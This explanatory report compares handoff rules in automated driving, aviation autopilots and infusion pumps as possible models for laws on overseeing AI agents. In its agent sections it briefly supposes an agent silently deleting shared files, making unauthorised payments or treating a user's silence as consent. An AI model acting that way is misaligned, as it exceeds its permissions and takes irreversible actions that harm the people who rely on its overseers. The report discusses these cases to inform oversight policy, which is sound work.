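# Machine-to-human handoff rules in driving, aviation and medicine as models for AI agent oversight law

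## What is a handoff rule, and why consider one for AI agents?

A handoff rule is a legal or technical requirement about how a machine passes control, or a decision, to a person. Cars that drive themselves on motorways, aircraft autopilots and hospital equipment such as infusion pumps are all subject to such rules. The rules cover when the machine must alert someone and what the alert must be like. Some also set how long the machine must keep working after the alert and what it must do if nobody responds.

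An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with limited supervision, taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Agents also reach points where a person ought to decide something, but lawmakers have so far given agent developers much less detailed instructions than car makers. Whether the handoff rules in driving, aviation and medicine could serve as a model depends on how they work in practice.

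### Three handoffs

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway and the driver's exit is coming up. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so a person has to drive from the exit onwards. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to request a takeover early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. The system keeps driving in the meantime and switches off if the driver takes over. If the driver does nothing, the car must bring itself to a controlled stop, but except in a severe failure it must wait at least ten seconds after the request starts before it begins to stop.

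Aviation rules do not generally expect an autopilot to keep flying while the crew gets ready to take over. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic when its airspeed readings went wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 2 h 10 min 05, without waiting for the crew to get ready, and the copilot who was flying said "I have the controls". According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, he then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died. The binding US rule, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its federal regulations), requires a visual and auditory warning to each pilot "following disengagement of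 the autopilot" but sets no waiting time.

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tube kinks, the pump detects the rising pressure, stops, and sounds an alarm. A nurse then straightens the tube and restarts the pump. If no nurse comes, the patient goes without the drug. This is harmless for an hour with some drugs, but dangerous within minutes if the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure.

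### The sequence they share

These cases have a common skeleton of five steps, although some machines skip a step or take two at once.

1. **Recognise a limit.** The machine detects that it is about to leave its operating limits, meaning the declared conditions under which it may act by itself, or that something has failed.
2. **Signal.** It issues a handoff request, which is any signal by which a machine asks a person to take over or decide. UN Regulation No. 157 has its own name for this request, the "transition demand".
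3. **Wait.** It keeps operating safely for a period, the waiting time. This is a duty on the machine. The ten seconds in the car regulation are the least the car must allow, and a driver who needs eleven has broken nothing in that regulation.
4. **Receive a human response.** Somebody takes over or decides. The takeover time runs from the request to the person's first *effective* action, which can come long after the first reaction. On flight 447 the pilot claimed the controls at once, and no effective action ever followed.
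5. **Fall back.** If nobody responds, the machine does something by itself, ideally reaching a safe state: a condition in which people can leave it alone without further harm arising.

The autopilot has no third step. The pump falls back at the same moment as it signals, because pushing a drug against a blocked tube is worse than stopping. The car can go through all five steps because it can usually keep driving for ten more seconds, and because a stopped car with its hazard lights on, though hardly safe on a motorway, is safer than a moving one with nobody in charge. So the sequence a legislator can require depends on whether the machine can carry on for a while after reaching its limit and whether stopping does any harm.

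### When an AI agent has to ask

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that act in their environment on a user's behalf "under limited direct supervision". The remaining supervision consists largely of requests for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how agents routinely stop work to make these requests. It also warns that an agent that does not ask can silently delete files or make unauthorised payments.

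In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software developer tells a coding agent to find out why a web shop's automated tests are failing and to fix the fault. The agent reads the code, runs the tests and traces the failure to some old records in a database that several teams share. Deleting the records would fix the tests, but the agent has no way to find out whether another team needs them, and nobody may be able to restore them. So before deleting them, it shows an approval prompt, a request for the user's permission to take that specific action.

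That prompt covers the first two steps of the sequence but leaves the rest open. The developer may be away or asleep. The agent could wait indefinitely, skip the deletion and continue with other parts of the job, or undo its earlier changes and end the task. A badly designed agent could treat silence as consent. Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent systems and identified six design patterns that a regulator could require, including controls for pausing the agent or taking over from it, and user-written rules about when it must seek approval. None of the six covers what the agent does when the user fails to answer. They do raise the related problem of whether an agent that a user interrupts should abort at once or finish its current step, and how it should roll back what it has already done. This is less of a problem for a car, which can nearly always slow down without leaving a half-finished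 transaction behind.

### Who has to be ready

Driving has a standard vocabulary for the person's side of the arrangement. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from an engineering society that writes many of the car industry's standards, sorts cars into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere a person could). At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. The three levels above that matter most for handoffs:

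- **Level 2:** the system steers and controls speed, while the driver supervises all the time and takes over immediately whenever necessary.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving while it is on. The person need not supervise but becomes, in the terms of the SAE table that Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reprints, the "fallback-ready user", who has to respond when the system asks.
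- **Level 4:** the system copes within its operating limits even if the person does not respond to a request.

People easily confuse levels 3 and 4, and clarifying the difference was the main change in the 2021 revision, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The levels also describe only how roles are divided, so a legislator who wants a particular fallback has to specify it. For example, engineers usually class automated lane keeping as level 3, which by definition relies on the driver to respond, but UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't.

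Agents have no agreed levels of this kind, and the same product can shift between roles. Feng and colleagues describe a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 browsing agent, which required the user to supervise directly while the agent was on a sensitive site such as a bank's or an email service. They compare it to requiring Tesla drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and add that a person can comply without paying attention. Watch mode is roughly level 2. An agent that works alone for an hour and then asks for approval is closer to level 3, except that nobody has checked whether the user is still there to respond.

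### Why laws name oversight and leave out the sequence

AI laws, most famously the EU AI Act, tend to require "human oversight". By Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers should be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong), interpret outputs, and intervene, override or disregard the system. This list covers what a person should be able to do, but not when the machine must alert that person, how long it must wait before acting, or what happens if the person is away. Mitchell and colleagues make a related complaint, that such frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision point.

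Part of the reason is probably scope. UN Regulation No. 157 covers one function on one class of road, and it requires the manufacturer to declare in advance the types of situation in which the car will ask the driver to take over. A general AI law has to fit hiring tools and medical scanners as well as coding agents. Even a law covering only agents would be hard to write, because developers build them to be flexible and so, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures beforehand.

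This makes the car rule harder to copy, but less so than it seems, because the car regulation does not depend on a complete list either. For "unplanned events", such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, it requires the system to request a handoff as soon as it detects the event. A rule can set out what must happen after a machine recognises a limit without naming every limit. But it cannot make the machine recognise one, and an agent that does not identify deleting the shared records as unusual will never prompt a human.

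### Which instruments bind

Handoff rules come in several legal forms, and they differ in who has to obey them.

A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds those it names. The EU AI Act counts as a statute, although it is officially called a "regulation".

*Type approval* is the official approval a product design must receive, after tests and document review, before anyone may sell the product. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer applies, supplies documentation, and provides a representative vehicle for testing. If the vehicle meets the requirements, the authority must grant approval. The regulation rests on a 1958 treaty and takes effect through the parties that apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) counts 59 of them. These parties also amend the regulation by vote. In 2025, all 37 parties present voted for one supplement.

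Aviation regulation pairs a short, binding *airworthiness rule* with a long *advisory* document. The US autopilot rule fits on about a page, while the companion circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, runs to around ninety pages before its appendices. The circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), describes itself as "neither mandatory nor regulatory". It sets out one acceptable way to comply, and a manufacturer may propose another. It uses "must" for the rule's requirements and "should" for its own advice. This division lets the rule stay vague where specific numbers would become outdated. For instance, the rule assumes that the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time" after a malfunction, and the circular discusses pilot reaction time in a separate passage.

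A *technical standard* is a document that an expert body publishes for voluntary use. SAE's levels are a "Recommended Practice", and the main international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, is also voluntary in itself. Standards gain force when somebody with power refers to them. The US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's levels in its policy on automated vehicles. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, this made them the de facto global standard. A rule for AI agents could take any of these forms, and a provision that would be too risky to lock into a statute might work well in advisory material.

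### Bainbridge's objection

All of these instruments assume that the person who receives the handoff can do something useful. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument against taking that for granted. Writing mainly about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck, she argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Automation therefore takes away the practice people need to handle the hardest situations, which are still left to them.

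Manual skill fades without use, she argued, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet by the time a takeover is necessary, something has usually gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. An operator also needs a mental picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act within seconds has very little information to go on. Watching the system more closely doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment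 in training.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a process must continue, as with an aircraft in the air, she recommended preparing operators for handoffs through practice, either by taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures too fast for any human to handle. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

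The paper argues from earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own, but a review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Flight 447 is also consistent with the paper's argument, although one accident with several causes cannot prove a general law. The BEA attributed the pilot's excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", as quoted in FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, and considered that a lack of training in high-altitude handling had made matters worse.

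Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and make a stronger claim, that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities oversight requires. Their evidence is preliminary and consists of users' own accounts and studies of AI tools that are mostly not agents. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a long plan.

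Bainbridge's plant operators suffered from having too little to do. Users of AI agents are worse off because they face a stream of approval prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues report that many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Bainbridge thought that frequent alarms at least gave operators experience of controlling the process. A developer who presses "approve" forty times a day gets no such benefit, because pressing it exercises none of the skills needed to judge the code.

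## What must an automated car do before it gives control back?

Paragraphs 5.4 and 5.5 of the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping set out, in about two pages, what the car must do before it gives control back. Several more pages cover warnings and controls. Nearly every sentence specifies what the car must do at a particular moment, with hardly anything on what the driver must do. Rules on driver behaviour belong to a different UN forum and to national law.

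The current figures come from the 01 series of amendments, which has been in force since 4 January 2023 and covers speeds up to 130 km/h. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the full text as document ECE/TRANS/505/Rev.3/Add.156/Amend.4. The EU's Official Journal carries the original 2021 version, which covers speeds only up to 60 km/h.

### What sets off a request

A driver can switch the system on only if certain conditions are met (paragraph 6.2.3). The driver must be in the seat, belted and able to take over. The road type and weather must be suitable, the system must have passed its self-check, and the event recorder must be working. If any of these conditions stops being met while the car is driving itself, the car must start a transition demand at once, unless another paragraph provides otherwise. A broken recorder is therefore enough to require handing control back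 to the driver, even if the car is driving well.

Under paragraph 5.4.2, the timing of the demand depends on how much notice the car has had. The motorway exit described earlier is a *planned event*, which the system knows about in advance, so the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching the exit (5.4.2.1).

For an *unplanned event*, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or an approaching ambulance, the car must start the demand as soon as it detects the event (5.4.2.2). It must do the same when it detects any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation (5.4.2.3).

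Paragraph 5.4.2 opens with a more general duty to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving. The regulation never defines "sufficient", but the phrase still gives an approval authority grounds to object to a car that meets every numerical requirement yet hands over too abruptly.

### Ten seconds is the least the car must wait

When the demand starts, the car gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and displays a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Any film or game on the car's built-in screens stops at the same moment (6.1.4), but this doesn't stop the driver from using a phone or reading a book. Within four seconds of the start, the car must strengthen the warning and keep it stronger until the demand ends. Unless the car is standing still, the stronger warning must include a signal the driver can feel (5.4.3.2 and 6.4.1).

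Meanwhile the car keeps driving. Under paragraph 5.4.3 it may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking its path. There is a small exception at very low speed. The car must also operate whatever the driver will need on taking over, such as the lights, wipers and demister (5.1.3).

If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stop. Paragraph 5.4.4.1 allows this to start no earlier than 10 seconds after the transition demand begins.

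This minimum applies to the car and does not set a deadline for the driver. If the driver takes the wheel before the car begins to stop, the handoff goes ahead, and the driver can still take over partway through the stopping manoeuvre (5.5.3). The paragraph also sets no latest time for the car to begin stopping. A manufacturer could design a car that keeps driving and asking the driver to take over for twenty seconds, as long as it can do so safely and still stop before any planned event.

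Takeover time has to be measured in experiments, and the ten-second figure is not such a measurement. A driver who needs fifteen seconds to make sense of the traffic gets no extra help from a rule that lets the car start braking at ten.

The regulation doesn't explain why the car has to wait, but without a minimum wait, the simplest way for a manufacturer to handle every difficulty would be to make the car brake as soon as the system became uncertain. The occupants might be fairly safe, but everyone behind them would meet a car stopping on a motorway for no visible reason. A minimum wait forces the manufacturer to build a car that can cope for a while after it has reached its limit.

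This requirement is hard to meet when the limit is a fault. Losing a single sensor counts as an ordinary failure unless something else also makes the system unsafe (2.11.3), so a car that loses one must ask for a takeover immediately and keep driving without it for at least ten seconds. To do that, the car needs spare sensors, or at least enough overlap between its sensors.

Severe failures are an exception. If the main control unit or the brakes fail, or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately (5.4.4.1.1). The manufacturer must declare in advance which types of severe failure will trigger this response (5.4.4.1.2), which makes it harder to label lesser problems as severe failures.

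### How the car stops

The manoeuvre must bring the car to a standstill unless the driver takes over first (5.5.1). The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which could be the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. A car that can change lanes during the manoeuvre must do so if necessary. Any car approved for more than 60 km/h must have that ability (5.2.3.1), while one approved only for lower speeds may stop in its lane.

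Paragraph 5.5.2 sets a target of braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²). This is firm braking, but the regulation treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre only above 5 m/s². The car may brake harder for a very short time to jolt an inattentive driver, or if it has a severe failure. The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts, and the indicators replace them during a lane change.

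A minimum risk manoeuvre is allowed to disturb other road users slightly more than ordinary driving. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3.0 m/s². During a minimum risk manoeuvre the limit rises to 3.7 m/s², and the car must only aim to stay within it. A car moving onto the hard shoulder may also leave a gap of half a second instead of a full second. The looser limits and the name "minimum risk" both reflect that the fallback is itself a hazard.

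Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car may not move away without manual input (5.5.4). The driver can't reactivate the system until they restart the engine (5.5.5), which prevents someone who has ignored a demand to take over from immediately resuming automated driving.

### How far ahead the car has to ask

For a planned event these rules combine into a simple formula:

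lead time = waiting time + stopping time

A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, takes 9.0 seconds to stop (its speed divided by its deceleration). Adding the ten-second wait gives a lead time of 19.0 seconds. The car covers 361 metres while waiting and another 163 metres while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so it must issue the takeover request at least 524 metres before the exit.

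The sum assumes the car holds its speed while it waits and then brakes at a constant rate. If it brakes at a gentler 2 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 326 metres and the total rises to 687. A car that slows down during the wait needs less distance. Moving to the hard shoulder may take more, since the car normally can't begin a lane change in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre.

The same calculation at lower speeds gives much shorter distances. The middle row uses the top speed of the fastest system that went on sale in Germany.

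| Speed | Distance during a 10 s wait | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total lead distance | Minimum forward sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The figures in the last column, which come from paragraph 7.1.1 (with interpolation for 95 km/h), are far smaller than those in the column before it. A car can request a handover 524 metres before an exit because the exit is on its map or route, but it has no such advance notice of a mattress lying in the road. At 130 km/h its sensors need a range of only 150 metres, about four seconds of driving.

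In that case the car must start a transition demand when it detects the mattress, but it can't rely on the driver responding. Paragraph 5.2.4 requires it to be able to stop by itself for a blocked lane at any operating speed. The minimum risk manoeuvre's 4 m/s² would not be enough, because stopping within 150 metres takes about 4.35 m/s² even if the brakes act instantly. Under paragraph 5.3, if a collision is imminent and only braking at 5 m/s² or more could avoid it, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving if appropriate. The system then carries on driving.

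The regulation also forbids the system to deactivate or unreasonably change its control strategy when the car won't avoid a collision (5.2.5.4). A manufacturer therefore can't design a car that switches itself off half a second before a crash and leaves the driver nominally in control, whereas no such restriction applied to the autopilot on Air France flight 447.

Together, these paragraphs require the car to handle anything that needs a response within a few seconds, and leave the human only the problems that can wait.

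### A driver who falls asleep

The car has to monitor the driver's availability before it needs to hand back control, because a transition demand is of little use if nobody can answer it. It checks that somebody is in the driving seat with the belt fastened, and it must start a demand if the driver unbuckles or if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second (6.1.2).

Telling whether the person in the seat could respond is harder. Paragraph 6.1.3.1 lists possible criteria, including blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the car's controls. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two such criteria have each indicated within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. It must then immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the car must start a transition demand.

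Suppose a driver at 130 km/h satisfies both criteria and then falls asleep. In the slowest case the regulation allows, the car takes 30 seconds to detect this, covering 1,083 metres. The warning then runs for 15 seconds, or 542 metres. The transition demand lasts another ten seconds, or 361 metres, before the car may begin to stop. By then 55 seconds have passed and the car has travelled almost 2 kilometres. Braking at 4 m/s² adds 163 metres.

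Two of those three numbers are maximums. A better monitoring system can detect closed eyes in a few seconds, and the regulation allows the system to treat a driver as unavailable at any time. It also requires the manufacturer to justify its choice of criteria and time intervals with evidence. The third number, ten seconds, is a minimum that better monitoring can't shorten, so the car must request a takeover for ten seconds even if the driver's seat is empty. Because the regulation sets no latest time for the manoeuvre to begin, 2 kilometres isn't strictly the maximum distance.

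Those 55 seconds are less alarming than they sound. The car drives as it did while the driver was awake, under the same duty to avoid collisions, and most sleepers would probably wake when the warning sounded. The sleeping driver matters if the car meets something it can't handle, but the car has to stop by itself in that case anyway. The monitoring limits how long the car can run without its human backup.

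Availability is also a fairly low standard. A driver absorbed in a film counts as available, because their eyes are open and their head moves now and then, but they don't know what the traffic is doing. The regulation applies a separate, stricter test for *attentiveness* when the driver takes over.

### Taking back the controls

The driver can always switch the system off with a dedicated control, which must stay visible while the system is active. The regulation requires protection against accidental deactivation, which could leave a car at motorway speed with nobody steering. Paragraph 6.2.4 suggests requiring a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The car must also make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system is switched off.

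During a transition demand, the driver can also take back control by holding the wheel, and the system switches off once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive (6.2.5.2). It checks whether the driver is looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors, or whether the driver's head is turned mainly towards the driving task (6.3.1.1). Someone who grabs the wheel while still staring at a phone has not completed the handoff, although turning the wheel firmly enough can still override the system.

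An override is an input that takes priority over the machine while the machine is still active. A driver might look up from a book, see brake lights and brake hard without touching the wheel. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking takes priority (6.3.2). The input also starts a transition demand (6.3.4). But the system keeps steering, because the driver is not holding the wheel. The regulation thus lets a person intervene in one part of the task without accidentally taking on the rest.

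The regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system "at any time", but paragraph 6.3.6 lets the car reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. In an emergency manoeuvre, the car may also delay switching the system off until the danger has passed (6.2.5.3). These powers are probably sensible, since a driver startled while watching a film may well swerve into the next lane. But they make the driver's authority depend on the machine's judgement, and the car's event recorder must log every time the system suppresses an input.

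After the automated system switches off, the car must not automatically switch to a lesser mode, such as cruise control, that keeps steering or controlling speed (6.2.6). The driver gets the whole driving task back, which avoids confusion about who is doing what. The car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking and stability control stay on.

### What the car records and how authorities test it

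The event recorder logs each activation and deactivation, transition demand and its cause, emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre, severe failure and detected collision (8.2.1). It distinguishes eight causes, so an investigator can tell a demand triggered by a planned exit from one triggered by the driver becoming unavailable. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to within a second and can be matched to the software version that was running. The data must survive a crash and resist tampering.

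According to a footnote, GRVA, the UN working party that prepares amendments to the regulation, was considering a storage capacity of 2,500 entries to cover six months of use. That is about 14 entries a day, which gives a rough idea of how often handoffs might happen, although the entries also include routine activations and deactivations.

The recorded times show, to within a couple of seconds, how long each driver took to switch the system off after a demand. This is not a full measure of takeover time, because a driver can switch the system off and still do nothing useful. The recorder is not required to log where the driver was looking.

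Before approval, the authority tests the car on a closed track and then on public roads. It chooses the test parameters and may induce faults or push the car to its operating limits. Its checks include planned and unplanned transitions, the escalation of warnings and the minimum risk manoeuvre. On public roads, it must test whether a driver can override the car with the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake. Testing scenarios such as the end of a motorway, a toll station or roadworks is only recommended. Whether the car passes depends on the technical requirements for the vehicle, so these tests are better evidence that it asks the driver to take over correctly than that ordinary drivers can cope with the request.

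After approval, the manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authority (Annex 4, paragraph 3.5.4). It must also have its safety processes independently audited periodically.

GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of later amendments mention no change to the four-second or ten-second limits. They describe Supplements 1 to 3 as dealing with recorder entries, references to other regulations and electromagnetic interference. Supplement 4, adopted in June 2025, tightened lane-change rules and revised the wording on the system's status after an engine start, so anyone copying the reactivation rule should check the newest text. GRVA put forward a fifth supplement for a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems. A sixth was still under consideration in mid-2026.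 GlobalAutoRegs describes the seventh, due for a vote in March 2027, as concerning safety management and consultation between approval authorities.

### The cars that used the rule

Two manufacturers brought such systems to German roads. Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). The company introduced it in the S-Class and the electric EQS in 2022, and the KBA raised the system's speed limit to 95 km/h at the end of 2024, according to the German technology site heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, a €6,000 option for the 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h.

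The operating limits were narrow. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) advertised that the system worked in the dark, but the enthusiast site BMWBlog reported that it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C. Mercedes also offered Drive Pilot in California and Nevada, which are outside the UN system, since the United States is not on the United Nations list of parties to the regulation. In those states, Drive Pilot needed daylight, clear weather and a car in front to follow, according to the car news site ArenaEV. With limits like these, the automated part of a trip could easily end when a traffic jam cleared.

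Neither company offers the feature on its latest models. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and out of the revised EQS, and BMW removed it with the 7 Series facelift that spring. Mercedes had told the trade magazine WardsAuto that it was working on a later level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, the regulation's 130 km/h. But by November 2026 its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company would skip level 3 and aim for level 4, with production after 2030. The worked examples at 130 km/h therefore describe what the regulation permits, and neither system ever reached that speed.

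The companies gave commercial reasons. BMW told reporters that demand was too low to make a profit, and Burzer said that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' actual needs. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes the problem to expensive technology that drivers could use in only a few situations.

Some of that expense follows from the handoff rule. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes' newer driver-assistance system into a level 3 system would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. A car needs that redundancy to keep driving safely after a failure while it waits for a person to take over. Both companies now concentrate on advanced level 2 systems, which fall under a different UN regulation, No. 171, and leave the driver responsible for watching the road throughout. These cheaper products,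 which place weaker duties on the machine, have replaced the level 3 systems. The handoff rule isn't the only cause, since a system that works mainly in traffic jams is hard to sell at €6,000 whatever the law requires. But the same substitution is a risk for any handoff law that applies only to machines whose makers admit that nobody is supervising them.

There seem to be no published figures for how often these cars issued transition demands in traffic, how long their drivers took to respond, or how many cars stopped by themselves. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) says BMW left the handover problem "managed rather than solved", but its public summary gives no field data. Without such data, neither the cars' years on the road nor their withdrawal shows whether the ten-second rule worked. The cars' recorders could help settle the question, but under the regulation, national law governs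 access to their data and nobody has to publish it.

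## What must an autopilot do when it disconnects?

The US autopilot rule, § 25.1329, sets no waiting time before disconnection, so an airliner's autopilot may stop flying the aircraft without advance notice. By the time the pilot hears the disconnect warning, the handoff has already happened.

The rule focuses on the aircraft's condition when the pilot takes over. It limits how far the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disconnects, requires displays that show what the automation is doing, and forbids designs that become dangerous when a pilot physically overrides the autopilot. An FAA circular adds figures for how long pilots may take to react to a failure.

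### Letting go gently

The rule applies to transport-category aeroplanes, meaning airliners and larger business jets. It treats the autopilot as one part of a "flight guidance system". The other main parts are autothrust, which sets engine power, and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer.

Paragraph (a) requires that each pilot be able to switch off the autopilot and autothrust quickly. The autopilot's disengagement buttons go on both control wheels and the autothrust's go on the thrust levers, so neither pilot has to let go of the controls. According to the FAA's circular, a pilot should be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without changing grip. Paragraph (b) requires the manufacturer to assess what would happen if a button failed. If the assessment shows a need for a backup, pulling a circuit breaker doesn't count as one.

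Paragraphs (c), (d) and (e) limit "transients", which are disturbances in the controls or flight path that are not explained by the crew's actions or the weather. Paragraph (n) defines two sizes of transient.

- A **minor transient** doesn't significantly reduce safety margins. It may give the pilots slightly more to do or cause passengers some discomfort.
- A **significant transient** may reduce safety margins a good deal and even injure people, though not fatally. But the pilots must be able to recover without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength".

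Switching the system on, or from one mode to another, may cause a minor transient at most. The same limit applies when the autopilot disengages in normal conditions. In rare conditions, or after a failure, a significant transient is acceptable.

Canada's aviation authority objected to including injuries in the definition because people could interpret it in different ways, but the FAA kept the wording. *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the Federal Register notice of the final rule, explains that the wording matches the categories the FAA already used for equipment failures, which leaves less to the judgement of individual certification staff. The rule also mentions alertness, which is unusual for an equipment rule. A design fails if recovery depends on the pilot paying exceptionally close attention.

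If ice or an engine failure unbalances the aircraft, the autopilot holds it straight by applying more and more force to the controls, and the pilots feel nothing until the autopilot disconnects and the aircraft jolts. The circular therefore recommends an alert while the autopilot can still hold the aircraft straight, under the heading "bark before bite". This is the closest that US autopilot rules come to a handoff request in advance, although the circular gives no minimum time between the alert and the disconnection.

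Paragraphs (f) to (i) cover what the pilots know before anything goes wrong. Controls for selecting a heading or a rate of climb must be plainly marked wherever pilots might misuse them. Even when it malfunctions, the system must not create hazardous loads or deviations, provided the pilot responds "within a reasonable period of time". There must also be some means of keeping the aircraft within a safe range of speeds. The FAA reworded the speed requirement after the French manufacturer Dassault pointed out that the draft seemed to rule out relying on an alert and the pilot's response to it.

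Paragraph (i) requires a display of the current mode, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate, and of any mode that is waiting to take over. The position of the selector switch does not meet this requirement, presumably because the system may have changed mode by itself since someone set the switch.

Paragraphs (j) and (k) set the alerts. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and an audible warning that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. This requirement was new to the US rule in 2006. The working group that drafted it, whose report is in the FAA's *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System*, took it from the European rule and reasoned that a pilot must take over immediately whatever the cause of the disengagement. The warning sounds even when a pilot deliberately switches the autopilot off. Under the circular, it should last long enough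 for the crew to recognise it, but not so long that it keeps them from talking to each other.

### Pushing against the autopilot

Under paragraphs (l) and (m), the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot pushes on the controls to override it, and the pilot must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while autothrust is on.

The circular describes two acceptable designs. In the first, the autopilot disengages when a pilot pushes or pulls the controls hard enough to show intent, but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into the seat. The FAA has accepted a threshold of about 25 pounds of force on some aircraft, except during the approach to landing. In the second, the autopilot stays on despite the pilot's force, and the manufacturer must show that neither sustained pressure nor a sudden release is dangerous. The circular warns in particular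 that an autopilot that meets resistance below the threshold may trim the aircraft the other way, causing a violent movement when it disengages.

Dassault argued that an override should not count as a normal event, because the pilot in command is responsible for using the system properly. The FAA replied that pilots, whatever their training, don't always disconnect the autopilot before moving the controls. They may need to avoid another aircraft, or may want to "assist" an autopilot that seems to be performing badly. The FAA classed overrides as normal, so the stricter limit on jolts applied to them. The working group had also considered prohibiting overrides in all cases, but advised against it because in some failures pushing hard on the controls might be the crew's last way of regaining control.

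### Why the FAA rewrote the rule in 2006

The old version of § 25.1329 covered only the autopilot. It required a quick release and, if the autopilot was linked to navigation equipment, a display of the mode. It did not require a disconnect warning or set a specific limit on jolts. The Federal Register notice lists three events that showed the gaps.

On 26 April 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots were confused about whether the autopilot was on during the approach. The autopilot counteracted their inputs, and they lost control while trying to climb away. In November 1995 an American Airlines MD-80 descended below its minimum altitude, clipped trees and landed short of the runway. In July 1996 an American Airlines MD-11 was descending on autopilot when the captain told the first officer to slow the descent. The aircraft pitched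 abruptly, with a force of 2.3 g, and then oscillated, injuring four people. After the MD-11 upset, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended autopilots that prevent upsets when a pilot moves the controls.

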